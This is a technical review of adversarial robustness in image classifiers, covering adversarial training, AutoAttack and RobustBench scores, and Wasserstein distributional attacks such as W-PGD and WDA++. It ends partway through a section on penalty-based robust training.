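# Training deep networks against adversarial distributions, and their robustness when one modality is perturbed

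## Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Typically, the attacker adds a pattern to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it another label. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate under such attacks. Most research on it assumes that the model takes one kind of input, usually images, and that the attacker may change every image by up to the same small amount. Two lines of work each drop one of these assumptions. In the first, the attacker has a single budget, which limits the total change to a dataset, and can divide it unevenly among the inputs. In the second, the model takes several kinds of input and the attacker can alter only one, for instance the images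 from a car's camera but not the data from its LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance).

Small changes can do this much damage because an image contains many numbers and the attacker can choose which way to move each one. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score for a wrong class were a plain weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight of size 0.1. An attacker could raise the score by about 9 by moving each number 0.03 in the right direction, although no single value would change visibly. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave enough like one over such small changes for the same attack to work.

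The budget, written δ or ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A norm measures the size of that change as a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a common budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use all of that on one colour value, which then moves by half its range, or spread it evenly over the image, moving each value by only about 2.3/255. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers alone.

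### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the network on attacked inputs. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters θ, $P$ for the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse (usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class). Adversarial training then aims at

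$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the altered image $x'$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In practice, the training program alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, it holds the parameters fixed and alters the images to raise the loss, then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower it. According to *MeanSparse* (2024), ordinary networks rely partly on features that imperceptible changes can disrupt, and adversarial training reduces the weight of those features.

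For a deep network the inner problem has no practical exact solution, so trainers use an approximate attack. The cheapest is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

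Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues in 2018, repeats a smaller step of size α and after each one projects the result back into the allowed set. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, write the ℓ∞ version as

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_\delta\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big).$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each colour value to within δ of its original. PGD finds stronger adversarial images than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

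Training with one-step FGSM attacks instead of multi-step PGD attacks saves computation, but it can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a noise-assisted form of FGSM training reached 22.68% accuracy under a strong test attack, close to the 23.78% of PGD training. At 32/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% with FGSM training and 4.13% with PGD training. Such a collapse is usually called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes resistant to the one-step attack used in training but to few others.

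TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two aims that plain adversarial training mixes. In the form that Bai and colleagues give, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}_{P}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta} L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. The second penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the unchanged and altered images, whether or not the original output was right. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A larger β gives more weight to stable predictions but usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images (clean accuracy).

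### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack overstates it, and for some years many defences looked good for that reason. AutoAttack, published by Croce and Hein in 2020, is the usual remedy. It runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune, and an image counts as robust only if none of them succeeds. The attacks include two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that raises the cross-entropy and one that targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. They also include Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

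*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) maintains a public ranking of robust models based on AutoAttack, and a library of the models. Its tutorial shows how much a model's score depends on the attack. On 50 test images, one well-known model scored 58% under plain PGD, 54% under the first of the self-adjusting versions, and 52% once the second had run as well. Fifty images are far too few for a reliable score, but scores typically fall in this way under stronger attacks.

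To enter the ranking, a model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies. The maintainers believe that defences that break these rules mostly obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

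That policy determines which model ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The top model is a large convolutional network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It dates from 2024, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026, and a month later Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that RobustBench contained no model newer than 2024. A higher robust accuracy of 75.28% is also reported for *MeanSparse*, which adds to the same network an operation that suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its mean. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack that replaces the added operation with a smoother stand-in when computing gradients lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

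For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The best model in the tables of Croce and colleagues has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. The tables are undated and omit a few entries from the full ranking, but given Bunzel's finding, 59.68% was probably still the highest robust accuracy in mid-2026. *MeanSparse* again reports a higher figure, 62.12% under AutoAttack, but the tables list it at 58.92%, presumably after the same kind of adapted attack.

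Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. An ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy scores 0.00% under AutoAttack. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* gives the ranking from late 2020, in which the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues scored 44.04%, TRADES 53.08% and the leader 65.87%. The best network since then scores about eight points higher than that leader. It misclassifies about 6% of the test images without any attack, and changes of 8/255 make it misclassify about another fifth.

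Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the robust models in RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, both for the ℓ∞ budgets above. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the average loss is similar for the exact matches alone, at 7.92 points.

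### Sharing the budget: the Wasserstein distance

All of these scores come from pointwise attacks, in which the limit applies to each image separately. A limit on the whole dataset would let an attacker change some images more and others less. Setting that limit requires a measure of how far the dataset has moved, usually the Wasserstein distance.

Picture a dataset as piles of sand. Each of $N$ images is a pile holding $1/N$ of the sand, and it sits at the point in space that its pixel values describe. The attacked dataset is another arrangement of the same amount of sand. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each old position to each new one, and moving sand costs the amount moved times the distance. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the cost of the cheapest plan. For a general order $p$, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein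 Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, define it,

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)} \mathbf{E}_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions, $\pi$ is a transport plan, and $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all plans from $P$ to $Q$. The points $z$ and $z'$ are labelled images. The distance $d$ between them is the norm of the change in pixels if the labels agree and infinite if they differ, so the attacker can alter images but not their correct labels.

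The order $p$ determines how heavily long moves count. Suppose an attacker with budget δ leaves three quarters of the images alone and moves the rest by equal amounts. Order 1 limits the average move, so each of the moved images can travel 4δ. Order 2 limits the root mean square, which allows 2δ. As $p$ grows, the most each can move approaches δ. At order infinity the distance is the longest move in the plan, so no image can travel further than δ, which is the pointwise attack again.

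All distributions within distance δ of the data form a Wasserstein ball. Training against the worst of them is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the choice of parameters that minimise the worst expected loss over a set of distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta} \mathbf{E}_{Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

With $p=\infty$, this is ordinary adversarial training against a pointwise attacker. With a finite $p$, the distributional attacker can do everything the pointwise attacker can and is stronger at the same nominal budget, because a ball of lower order contains every ball of higher order with the same radius, as Le and colleagues note.

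The extra strength comes from sharing the budget across images, which a pointwise attacker cannot do. Suppose four images lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 from the decision boundary (the surface at which the network's answer changes), and δ is 1. A pointwise attacker can move each image by at most 1, so it pushes only the first two across and leaves accuracy at 50%. An attacker limited by the order-1 distance can move the images by an average of 1, or 4 in total, which is exactly enough to bring all four to the boundary. At order 2, the squared moves may total 4, which is enough to bring three images there. Bai and colleagues give the same intuition, that the attacker should nudge the images near the boundary and save the budget for those further away.

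The drop in accuracy under such an attack is therefore partly due to the definition, since the same δ permits more. The distributional attacker also needs more knowledge. Bai and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the network and the data distribution perfectly, whereas someone who alters a single photograph has no dataset over which to spread a budget. The Wasserstein ball fits better when the attacker can alter many inputs, or when the concern is data that differ from the training set for reasons unrelated to an attack.

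### Several modalities and one attacker

A modality is one kind of input to a model, such as image, sound, text or depth. A multimodal model takes in two or more modalities, and combining them is called fusion. In early fusion, the model joins the raw inputs, or features close to them, before most of the processing. For example, a driving system might project LiDAR distances onto the camera image and feed the network one combined array. In middle fusion, each modality has its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a list of features, and later layers merge these features and process them together. In late fusion, each modality has a complete model with its own output, and a final rule such as averaging or voting combines the outputs. Many real systems mix these approaches, merging features at several depths.

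Suppose a model takes inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, one per modality. The attacker has a separate budget for each, $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$, because a change of 8/255 in pixel values has no natural equivalent in a sound wave or a sentence. A single-modality attack sets all but one of these budgets to zero. A joint attack with the full set of budgets can make any change that a single-modality attack can, so the model's accuracy under the worst single-modality attack is never lower than under the worst joint attack with the same budgets.

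When only one modality is perturbed, failure is more informative than success, which is the opposite of the distributional case. A model that withstands changes to its camera image alone may still fail when the LiDAR data changes too, so its success is fairly weak evidence of robustness. If the model fails even though its LiDAR data is correct, the fault lies at least partly in how it combines the two inputs.

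## Attacks that share one budget over a whole dataset

An attacker with a shared budget may replace the data distribution $P$ with any distribution $Q$ in the Wasserstein ball of radius δ around it. Write $S$ for the set of labelled images that the network classifies correctly, and $Q(S)$ for the share of $Q$ that lies in this set. The network's robust accuracy is then its accuracy on the worst distribution in the ball:

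$$A_\delta=\inf_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta}Q(S).$$

In an experiment, $P$ is the test set, with the same weight on every image.

### From order infinity to order 1

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that the distributional attacker is at least as strong as the pointwise attacker at every order $p$. A pointwise attacker with budget δ moves each image to the worst point within distance δ of it. Together, these moves form a transport plan. No image moves further than δ, so the average of the $p$-th powers of the distances moved is at most $\delta^p$. The Wasserstein distance is the $p$-th root of the smallest such average over all transport plans, so it is at most δ. The pointwise attacker's dataset therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius δ, and the distributional attacker can choose that dataset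 or a worse one.

At order infinity, the two attackers are equally strong because neither can move any image further than δ. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows more generally that the worst expected loss over an order-infinity ball equals the average of the worst losses a pointwise attacker can cause.

Lower orders give larger balls because, for any set of moves, the average length is at most the root mean square length, which is at most the length of the longest move. An attack that satisfies the limit at one order therefore also satisfies it at every lower order.

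Staib and Jegelka tested the effect of the order on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks against attackers of order 2, 3, 4 and 7 with a shared budget of 0.1 and recorded how much each attacker perturbed each image. As the order rose, the sizes of the perturbations clustered around 0.1, which is the limit for a pointwise attacker on every image.

### Four images and a budget of 8

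Suppose a network correctly classifies all four images in a test set. The smallest changes that would make it misclassify them are 2, 4, 10 and 20, in units of 1/255, and the budget is 8. A pointwise attacker can cause errors on the first two images but not the others, so accuracy falls to 50%.

For an attacker of order 2, the mean of the squared moves may be at most 64, so the squared moves of the four images may total at most 256. Making the network misclassify the images takes squared moves of 4, 16, 100 and 400. The three smallest total 120, which leaves 136, too little for the whole of the last image. However, a transport plan may split an image by moving part of its probability mass and leaving the rest. The attacker can therefore move 136/400, or 34%, of the last image's mass. The network still classifies the other 66% correctly, so its accuracy is 66% of one quarter, or 16.5%.

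At order 1, the moves themselves can total up to 32. Moving the three nearest images uses 16, and the remaining 16 is enough to move 80% of the last image's weight, leaving 5% accuracy. If the attacker can't split an image's weight, the attack ends after the third image at either order, and accuracy is 25%.

An attacker could split an image by altering it on only some of the occasions when the network receives it, such as 34% of them. Splitting makes little difference with realistic numbers of images. An attacker who starts by flipping the images that use the least budget has to split only the last one the budget reaches, and in a test set of 10,000 that image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for the loss. If an attacker may only move whole images, the average loss they can cause is at most $LD/N$ lower than if they could split them,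 where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change, $D$ is the furthest that one image can move and $N$ is the number of images.

Flipping the cheapest images first is in fact the best strategy. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that the order-1 problem is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a sack of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. The greedy solution is to take whatever gives the most value per unit of weight. Here all images are worth the same, so the attacker takes the nearest ones. Writing $d(x)$ for the distance from an image to the nearest point that the network misclassifies, they start from a formula for the worst error rate that does not require constructing the attack:

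$$\min_{t>0}\Big\{\delta t+\mathbf{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-t\,d(x))\big]\Big\}.$$

For the four images, the minimum is at $t=1/20$. The first term is then 0.4 and the second is 0.55, the average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. They add up to a worst error rate of 95%, which matches the accuracy of 5% above.

At order 1, therefore, even a tiny budget lowers accuracy. With a budget of 0.4, a pointwise attacker cannot flip any of the four images. An order-1 attacker can use the dataset's total budget of 1.6 on the image at distance 2 and flip 80% of it, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%. Pointwise accuracy depends only on how many images lie further than δ from an error, whereas order-1 accuracy depends on the most vulnerable images' average distance from an error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the best classifier against an order-1 attacker makes that average as large as possible for some fraction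 of the data.

### The first-order approximation

For a deep network nobody knows the distances in advance, and finding them takes a separate search for each image. Bai and colleagues avoid this by asking how fast the worst loss rises as the budget grows from zero. Write $J(x,y)$ for the network's loss on an image, and $V(\delta)$ for the worst expected loss over the ball of radius δ, so that $V(0)$ is the loss on unchanged data. For orders above 1, their theorem states that

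$$V(\delta)=V(0)+\delta\Upsilon+o(\delta),\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\mathbf{E}_P\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The term $o(\delta)$ is an error that shrinks faster than δ. The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of change in the image. If an ℓ2 norm limits the change, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the gradient. If an ℓ∞ norm limits the change, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the attacker can change every pixel value at once.

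The theorem follows from a general result by Bartl and colleagues from 2021, but a short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Let $g$ be the dual norm of the gradient at one image. If the attacker moves that image a small distance $m$ in the best direction, the loss rises by about $g\,m$. The attacker now has to choose a distance for each image so as to make the average of $g\,m$ as large as possible, while the average of $m^p$ stays at or below $\delta^p$. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

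$$\mathbf{E}[g\,m]\le\big(\mathbf{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q}\big(\mathbf{E}[m^p]\big)^{1/p}\le\Upsilon\,\delta.$$

The attacker reaches this bound by setting

$$m=\delta\Big(\frac{g}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}.$$

At order 2, $q$ is also 2, and each image moves in proportion to its gradient norm. For four images with gradient norms 1, 1, 3 and 5 and a budget of 1, the mean of the squared norms is 9, so Υ is 3, and the images move by 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 5/3. The average loss rises by about 3. A pointwise attacker would move every image by 1 and raise the average loss by 2.5.

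At order infinity, $q$ is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every image moves by δ regardless of its gradient, as in FGSM. As the order falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and almost the whole budget goes to the image with the steepest loss. Staib and Jegelka had already noted in 2017 that a linearised version of the shared-budget problem has a closed-form solution, which they used in training.

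The approximation is reliable only for small budgets. Bai and colleagues report that 8/255 is outside the linear range for most of the networks on RobustBench. Under pointwise ℓ∞ attacks, the cross-entropy curves upwards, so the formula underestimates the loss. Their order-2 attacks use a different loss, which curves the other way, so the formula overestimates it. An attack at normal budgets therefore has to take many small steps and recompute the gradients at each one.

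### W-PGD

W-PGD, the multi-step attack that Bai and colleagues built from the theorem, applies this rule repeatedly:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{proj}_\delta\Big(x^t+\alpha\,h\big(\nabla_xJ(x^t,y)\big)\,\Big(\frac{\|\nabla_xJ(x^t,y)\|_*}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and $h$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, which is the sign of the gradient under an ℓ∞ norm and the gradient divided by its length under an ℓ2 norm. Each round begins by computing the gradients for all the test images, because Υ depends on all of them. Every image then moves by its own amount. The projection measures how far the whole dataset has moved, $d$, and multiplies each image's total change by δ/$d$, which returns the dataset to the edge of the ball. Finally, the program clips pixel values to between 0 and 1. With order infinity and an ℓ∞ norm, the step is the same as in ordinary PGD.

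Computing $d$ exactly would require a solver that finds the matching between original and altered images with the smallest overall distance. Bai and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they paired each image with its own altered version instead. That pairing is one of many possible transport plans, so the true distance is at most the distance it gives, and the attack stays within its budget.

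#### A loss that is zero on misclassified images

W-PGD raises the average loss, but the attacker's goal is to cause misclassifications. This difference matters less for a pointwise attacker, because further PGD steps on a misclassified image are wasted but take nothing away from other images. When the images share a budget, every further change to a misclassified image leaves less for the rest. Cross-entropy makes this worse, because its gradient tends to be small on images that the network classifies correctly with confidence and large on those it gets wrong. A rule that moves images in proportion to their gradients therefore uses the most budget on images that are already misclassified.

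AutoAttack's other loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), has a similar fault. Let $z_y$ be the network's score for the correct class and $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}$ the three highest scores. For an image that the network classifies correctly,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

For a misclassified image, $z_{(1)}$ replaces $z_{(2)}$ in the numerator. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores. If the correct class has a score of 6 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR loss is −0.4. If the correct class has 4, a wrong class has 6, and the third score is still 1, the loss is +0.4, and an attacker can raise it further.

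The rectified version, ReDLR, equals DLR for correctly classified images and zero for all others. Once the network misclassifies an image, the gradient becomes zero and the attack stops pushing that image. If the next projection shrinks the perturbation enough that the network classifies the image correctly again, the gradient returns and the attack resumes.

Bai and colleagues compared the losses on the robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the networks' average accuracies under W-PGD at order 2 and, for a pointwise comparison, under AutoAttack.

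| Attack | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pointwise) | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W-PGD with DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

Because the order-2 ball contains every pointwise attack with the same budget, the true worst-case accuracy at order 2 cannot be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. W-PGD with the DLR loss leaves accuracy at 79.00% under the ℓ∞ norm, 21 points above that bound, so the attack searches poorly and its result is little evidence about the networks' robustness. ReDLR differs from DLR only on misclassified images, and switching to it lowers the average accuracy to 45.46%.

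Individual networks differ widely around these averages. In the ℓ∞ comparison, a network by Wang and colleagues had the highest pointwise accuracy, 70.69%, but fell to 55.17% under W-PGD. A network by Gowal and colleagues had a lower pointwise accuracy, 66.11%, but kept 59.34%, the most of any network. The NeurIPS 2023 version of the paper adds tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for ℓ∞ changes only, and accuracy again falls below the pointwise figures on both.

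That version also checks how well W-PGD uses its budget. Bai and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and ran the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. It succeeded on all 1,000, and the root mean square of the changes was 0.000711, or about 0.18/255. An ideal order-2 attacker with that budget could therefore flip every image, while W-PGD flipped 934. The budget is less than a fifth of one brightness step, so the network was probably not robust, and the test shows only that W-PGD comes fairly close to the best allocation when images are easy to flip.

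### WDA and WDA++

On robust networks W-PGD turns out to be much further from the optimum. Le and colleagues, in a paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026, introduced two attacks that allow an image to be split. Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA) keeps the $N$ original images and adds $N$ altered copies, so that the attacked distribution has up to $2N$ points:

$$P_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\Big(1-\frac1{\kappa_i}\Big)\delta_{x_i}+\frac1{\kappa_i}\,\delta_{x_i'}\Big].$$

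Here $\delta_{x_i}$ and $\delta_{x_i'}$ are unit probability masses at the original image and its altered copy, respectively (they are not budgets). The number $\kappa_i\ge1$ determines how much mass each image gets.

Plain WDA uses the same κ for every image. With κ = 1, all the mass moves and the attack is pointwise. With κ = 2, half of each image's mass stays in place, so the other half can move further, up to $\kappa^{1/p}$ times the budget. For a budget of 8/255, the limit is 16/255 at order p = 1 and about 11.3/255 at order p = 2.

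To find the altered copy, WDA tries a step for each wrong class in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score. It keeps the step that brings a wrong class furthest ahead. After ten rounds, it fixes one wrong class as the target for the remaining ten. Le and colleagues fix the target because an attack that keeps switching between classes can go back and forth without reaching any of them.

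Plain WDA has two weaknesses as a distributional attack. With κ = 2, half of the mass consists of unchanged images, so accuracy cannot fall below half the clean accuracy, however strong the changes to the other half. It also gives every image the same maximum distance, so it does not shift the budget towards images that a small change would cause the network to misclassify.

WDA++ does, and its procedure is close to the calculation for the four images above:

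1. For each correctly classified image, the attack takes steps with no limit on the total distance until the network makes a mistake. To save time on CIFAR-10 it considers only the five wrong classes with the highest scores (ten on CIFAR-100 and twenty on ImageNet).
2. A binary search along the last step finds the point where the answer changes, and the distance from the original image to that point becomes the image's price. If no mistake occurs within the allowed number of steps, the price is infinite.
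3. The attack sorts the images by price and moves them in that order until the shared budget runs out. The last image it can afford may be split.

The search does not always find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so it may overestimate how much of the budget each error requires. The accuracy measured under WDA++ is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, as with any attack.

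Le and colleagues tested both attacks on networks from RobustBench. The table gives the accuracies of three of them: the WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, which leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, a CIFAR-100 network by Cui and colleagues, and the Swin-L model by Xu and colleagues for ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR networks and 4/255 for the ImageNet model.

| Attack | Order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
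|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.68% | 73.85% | 78.62% |
| AutoAttack | ∞ | 73.71% | 39.18% | 59.68% |
| WDA, κ = 2 | 2 | 77.09% | 50.42% | 62.09% |
| W-PGD | 2 | 58.71% | 24.64% | 48.68% |
| WDA++ | 2 | 46.46% | 10.85% | 30.96% |
| WDA, κ = 2 | 1 | 65.25% | 43.68% | 54.86% |
| WDA++ | 1 | 32.90% | 6.71% | 17.96% |

At order 2, plain WDA is weaker than AutoAttack on all three networks, even though WDA's rules are looser. On the CIFAR-10 network, plain WDA's floor is half of 93.68%, or 46.84%, and WDA++ gets below that. WDA++ also beats W-PGD by about 12 points at the same order and budget, which is a fair comparison because both attacks are subject to the same rules.

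Le and colleagues give two reasons for W-PGD's weaker results. One is that it keeps a single altered version of each image, which they say effectively makes it a pointwise attack. This is unconvincing because W-PGD moves some images further than others, which a pointwise attacker with the same budget cannot do. Staib and Jegelka's bound also implies that an attacker who never splits an image loses almost nothing on a large dataset. WDA++ splits at most one image, so the $2N$ points cannot explain its advantage.

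Their other reason is more convincing. W-PGD's projection scales all the changes by the same factor. The share of the budget used on images that are too hard to flip is therefore wasted, while an image that has only just crossed the decision boundary may be pulled back across it. The gradient rule adds to the problem. Suppose two images have the same gap between the correct score and the best wrong score, but the gap closes twice as fast on one. That image needs half as much change to flip, yet at order 2 its first step is twice as long. This rule is best for raising the average loss, but it divides the budget poorly when the goal is to flip images. WDA++ gives each image exactly the change it needs to flip, and leaves an image unchanged if that change would not fit within the budget.

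### Whether RobustBench overestimates robustness

Le and colleagues conclude from these results that AutoAttack and RobustBench "significantly overestimate robustness", because they test only pointwise attacks. Their argument rests partly on certificates, which are proved bounds on the loss under every attack in a set. Many of these bounds apply to the order-1 ball, but researchers usually test the same networks with pointwise attacks, which explore only a small part of that ball, so the bound looks looser than it is. WDA++ is therefore a better test of an order-1 certificate than AutoAttack.

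The argument is much weaker as a criticism of RobustBench's figures, because the benchmark measures accuracy when no image changes by more than 8/255. If a distributional attacker also kept every image within that limit, a pointwise attacker could produce the same dataset, or use the worse of the two versions where the distributional attacker splits an image. Every error beyond the pointwise worst case must therefore involve an image that has moved by more than 8/255.

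The results for the Bartoldson network allow an estimate of how far WDA++ moves the images it flips. AutoAttack flips 20.0% of the test images from correctly to incorrectly classified. WDA++ at order 1 flips 60.8%, with a budget of 8/255 averaged over the whole test set. If it uses the entire budget, the images it flips move by 13.2/255 on average. The additional 40.8% that AutoAttack could not flip all need more than 8/255, and the budget allows them at most 19.6/255 on average.

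At order 1, the 65.25% reported for plain WDA is the average of the clean accuracy, 93.68%, and the accuracy on copies perturbed by up to 16/255. The accuracy on the copies is therefore about 36.8%. This is the accuracy under a pointwise attack with twice the usual budget, and it is only four points above the 32.90% for WDA++. Most of the drop that WDA++ causes at order 1 would also appear in an ordinary robustness test at 16/255.

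WDA++ also has no cap on how much it may change a single image. It takes up to about 20 steps of 0.02 each, so in principle a pixel value could move by around 0.4 of its range, and the only restraint is that the images needing the largest changes are attacked last. A limit of 8/255 on each image keeps every change faint, but a shared budget does not guarantee this. An image of a cat might change so much that a person would no longer call it a cat, and the network would still be marked wrong for not calling it one. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Le and colleagues report how far the most heavily altered images moved, so it is unclear how often this happens.

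RobustBench slightly overestimates robustness even by its own rules. Le and colleagues also put the pointwise form of WDA inside Adaptive Auto Attack, a combination of attacks that Liu and colleagues published in 2022. This lowers the Bartoldson network's accuracy from 73.71% under AutoAttack to 73.54%. The difference is larger on ImageNet, where a ConvNeXt-B model falls from 55.82% to 53.18%. WDA accounts for little of this drop, however, because Adaptive Auto Attack with its original PGD component already lowers accuracy to 53.19%.

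Distributional attacks may be more useful for comparing networks than for correcting their scores. In Bai and colleagues' tables, the networks of Sehwag and colleagues and Rade and colleagues have almost the same pointwise accuracy at 8/255, 62.79% and 62.83%. Under W-PGD at order 2, Sehwag's network keeps 56.67% and Rade's 47.57%. The difference seems real, because Rade's network was already losing pointwise accuracy faster at smaller budgets, falling by 17.5 points between 4/255 and 8/255 compared with 14.5 for Sehwag's. A score at a single budget doesn't measure how steeply accuracy declines, but a distributional attack partly does because it moves images by different distances.

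Such comparisons still depend on the strength of the attack. Under WDA++ at order 1, a CIFAR-10 network by Xu and colleagues keeps 36.27% accuracy, compared with 32.90% for the Bartoldson network, although under AutoAttack it is almost ten points behind. The full AutoAttack lowers accuracy on Xu's network about three points further than its best gradient-based component does alone, a larger gap than on the other CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ comparison. WDA++ also relies on gradients, so it may have missed errors on that network.

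## Training that charges the attacker for moving each input

A distributional attack on a finished network has to solve the budget-sharing problem only once, but training has to solve it again after every parameter update. Because the shared budget links all the images, this would be far too slow with 50,000 training images. The usual solution is to replace the budget with a penalty for each move the attacker makes. Each image can then be handled separately, so training can proceed in small batches.

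### From a budget to a price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this idea for attackers of order 2. Write $J(x,y)$ for the loss on an image, as before, and γ for the price per unit of squared distance. The most an attacker can gain from one image, after paying for the move, is

$$\varphi_\gamma(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{J(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

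A result called strong duality connects this quantity to $V(\delta)$, the worst expected loss over the Wasserstein ball of order 2 and radius δ:

$$V(\delta)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\delta^2+\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(x,y)]\big\}.$$

Computing the left side directly requires searching over all distributions in the ball, while the right side requires one maximisation per image and a search over a single number, the penalty on moving inputs. Blanchet and Murthy proved a general version in 2016, and Sinha and colleagues give another proof for continuous, convex transport costs.

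The left side cannot exceed the right. For any attack within the budget and any penalty weight $\gamma$, the loss on a moved image equals the attacker's net gain plus the penalty for the move. The net gain is at most $\varphi_\gamma$, and the penalties average at most $\gamma\delta^2$.

The harder half of the proof shows that some penalty makes the two sides equal. Raising the penalty reduces the total distance the attacker moves the images, from above the budget to below it. Usually some penalty in between makes the total equal the budget. If the total instead jumps past the budget at a certain penalty, then at that penalty two positions for some image are equally good for the attacker, who can split the image between them so that the total equals the budget.

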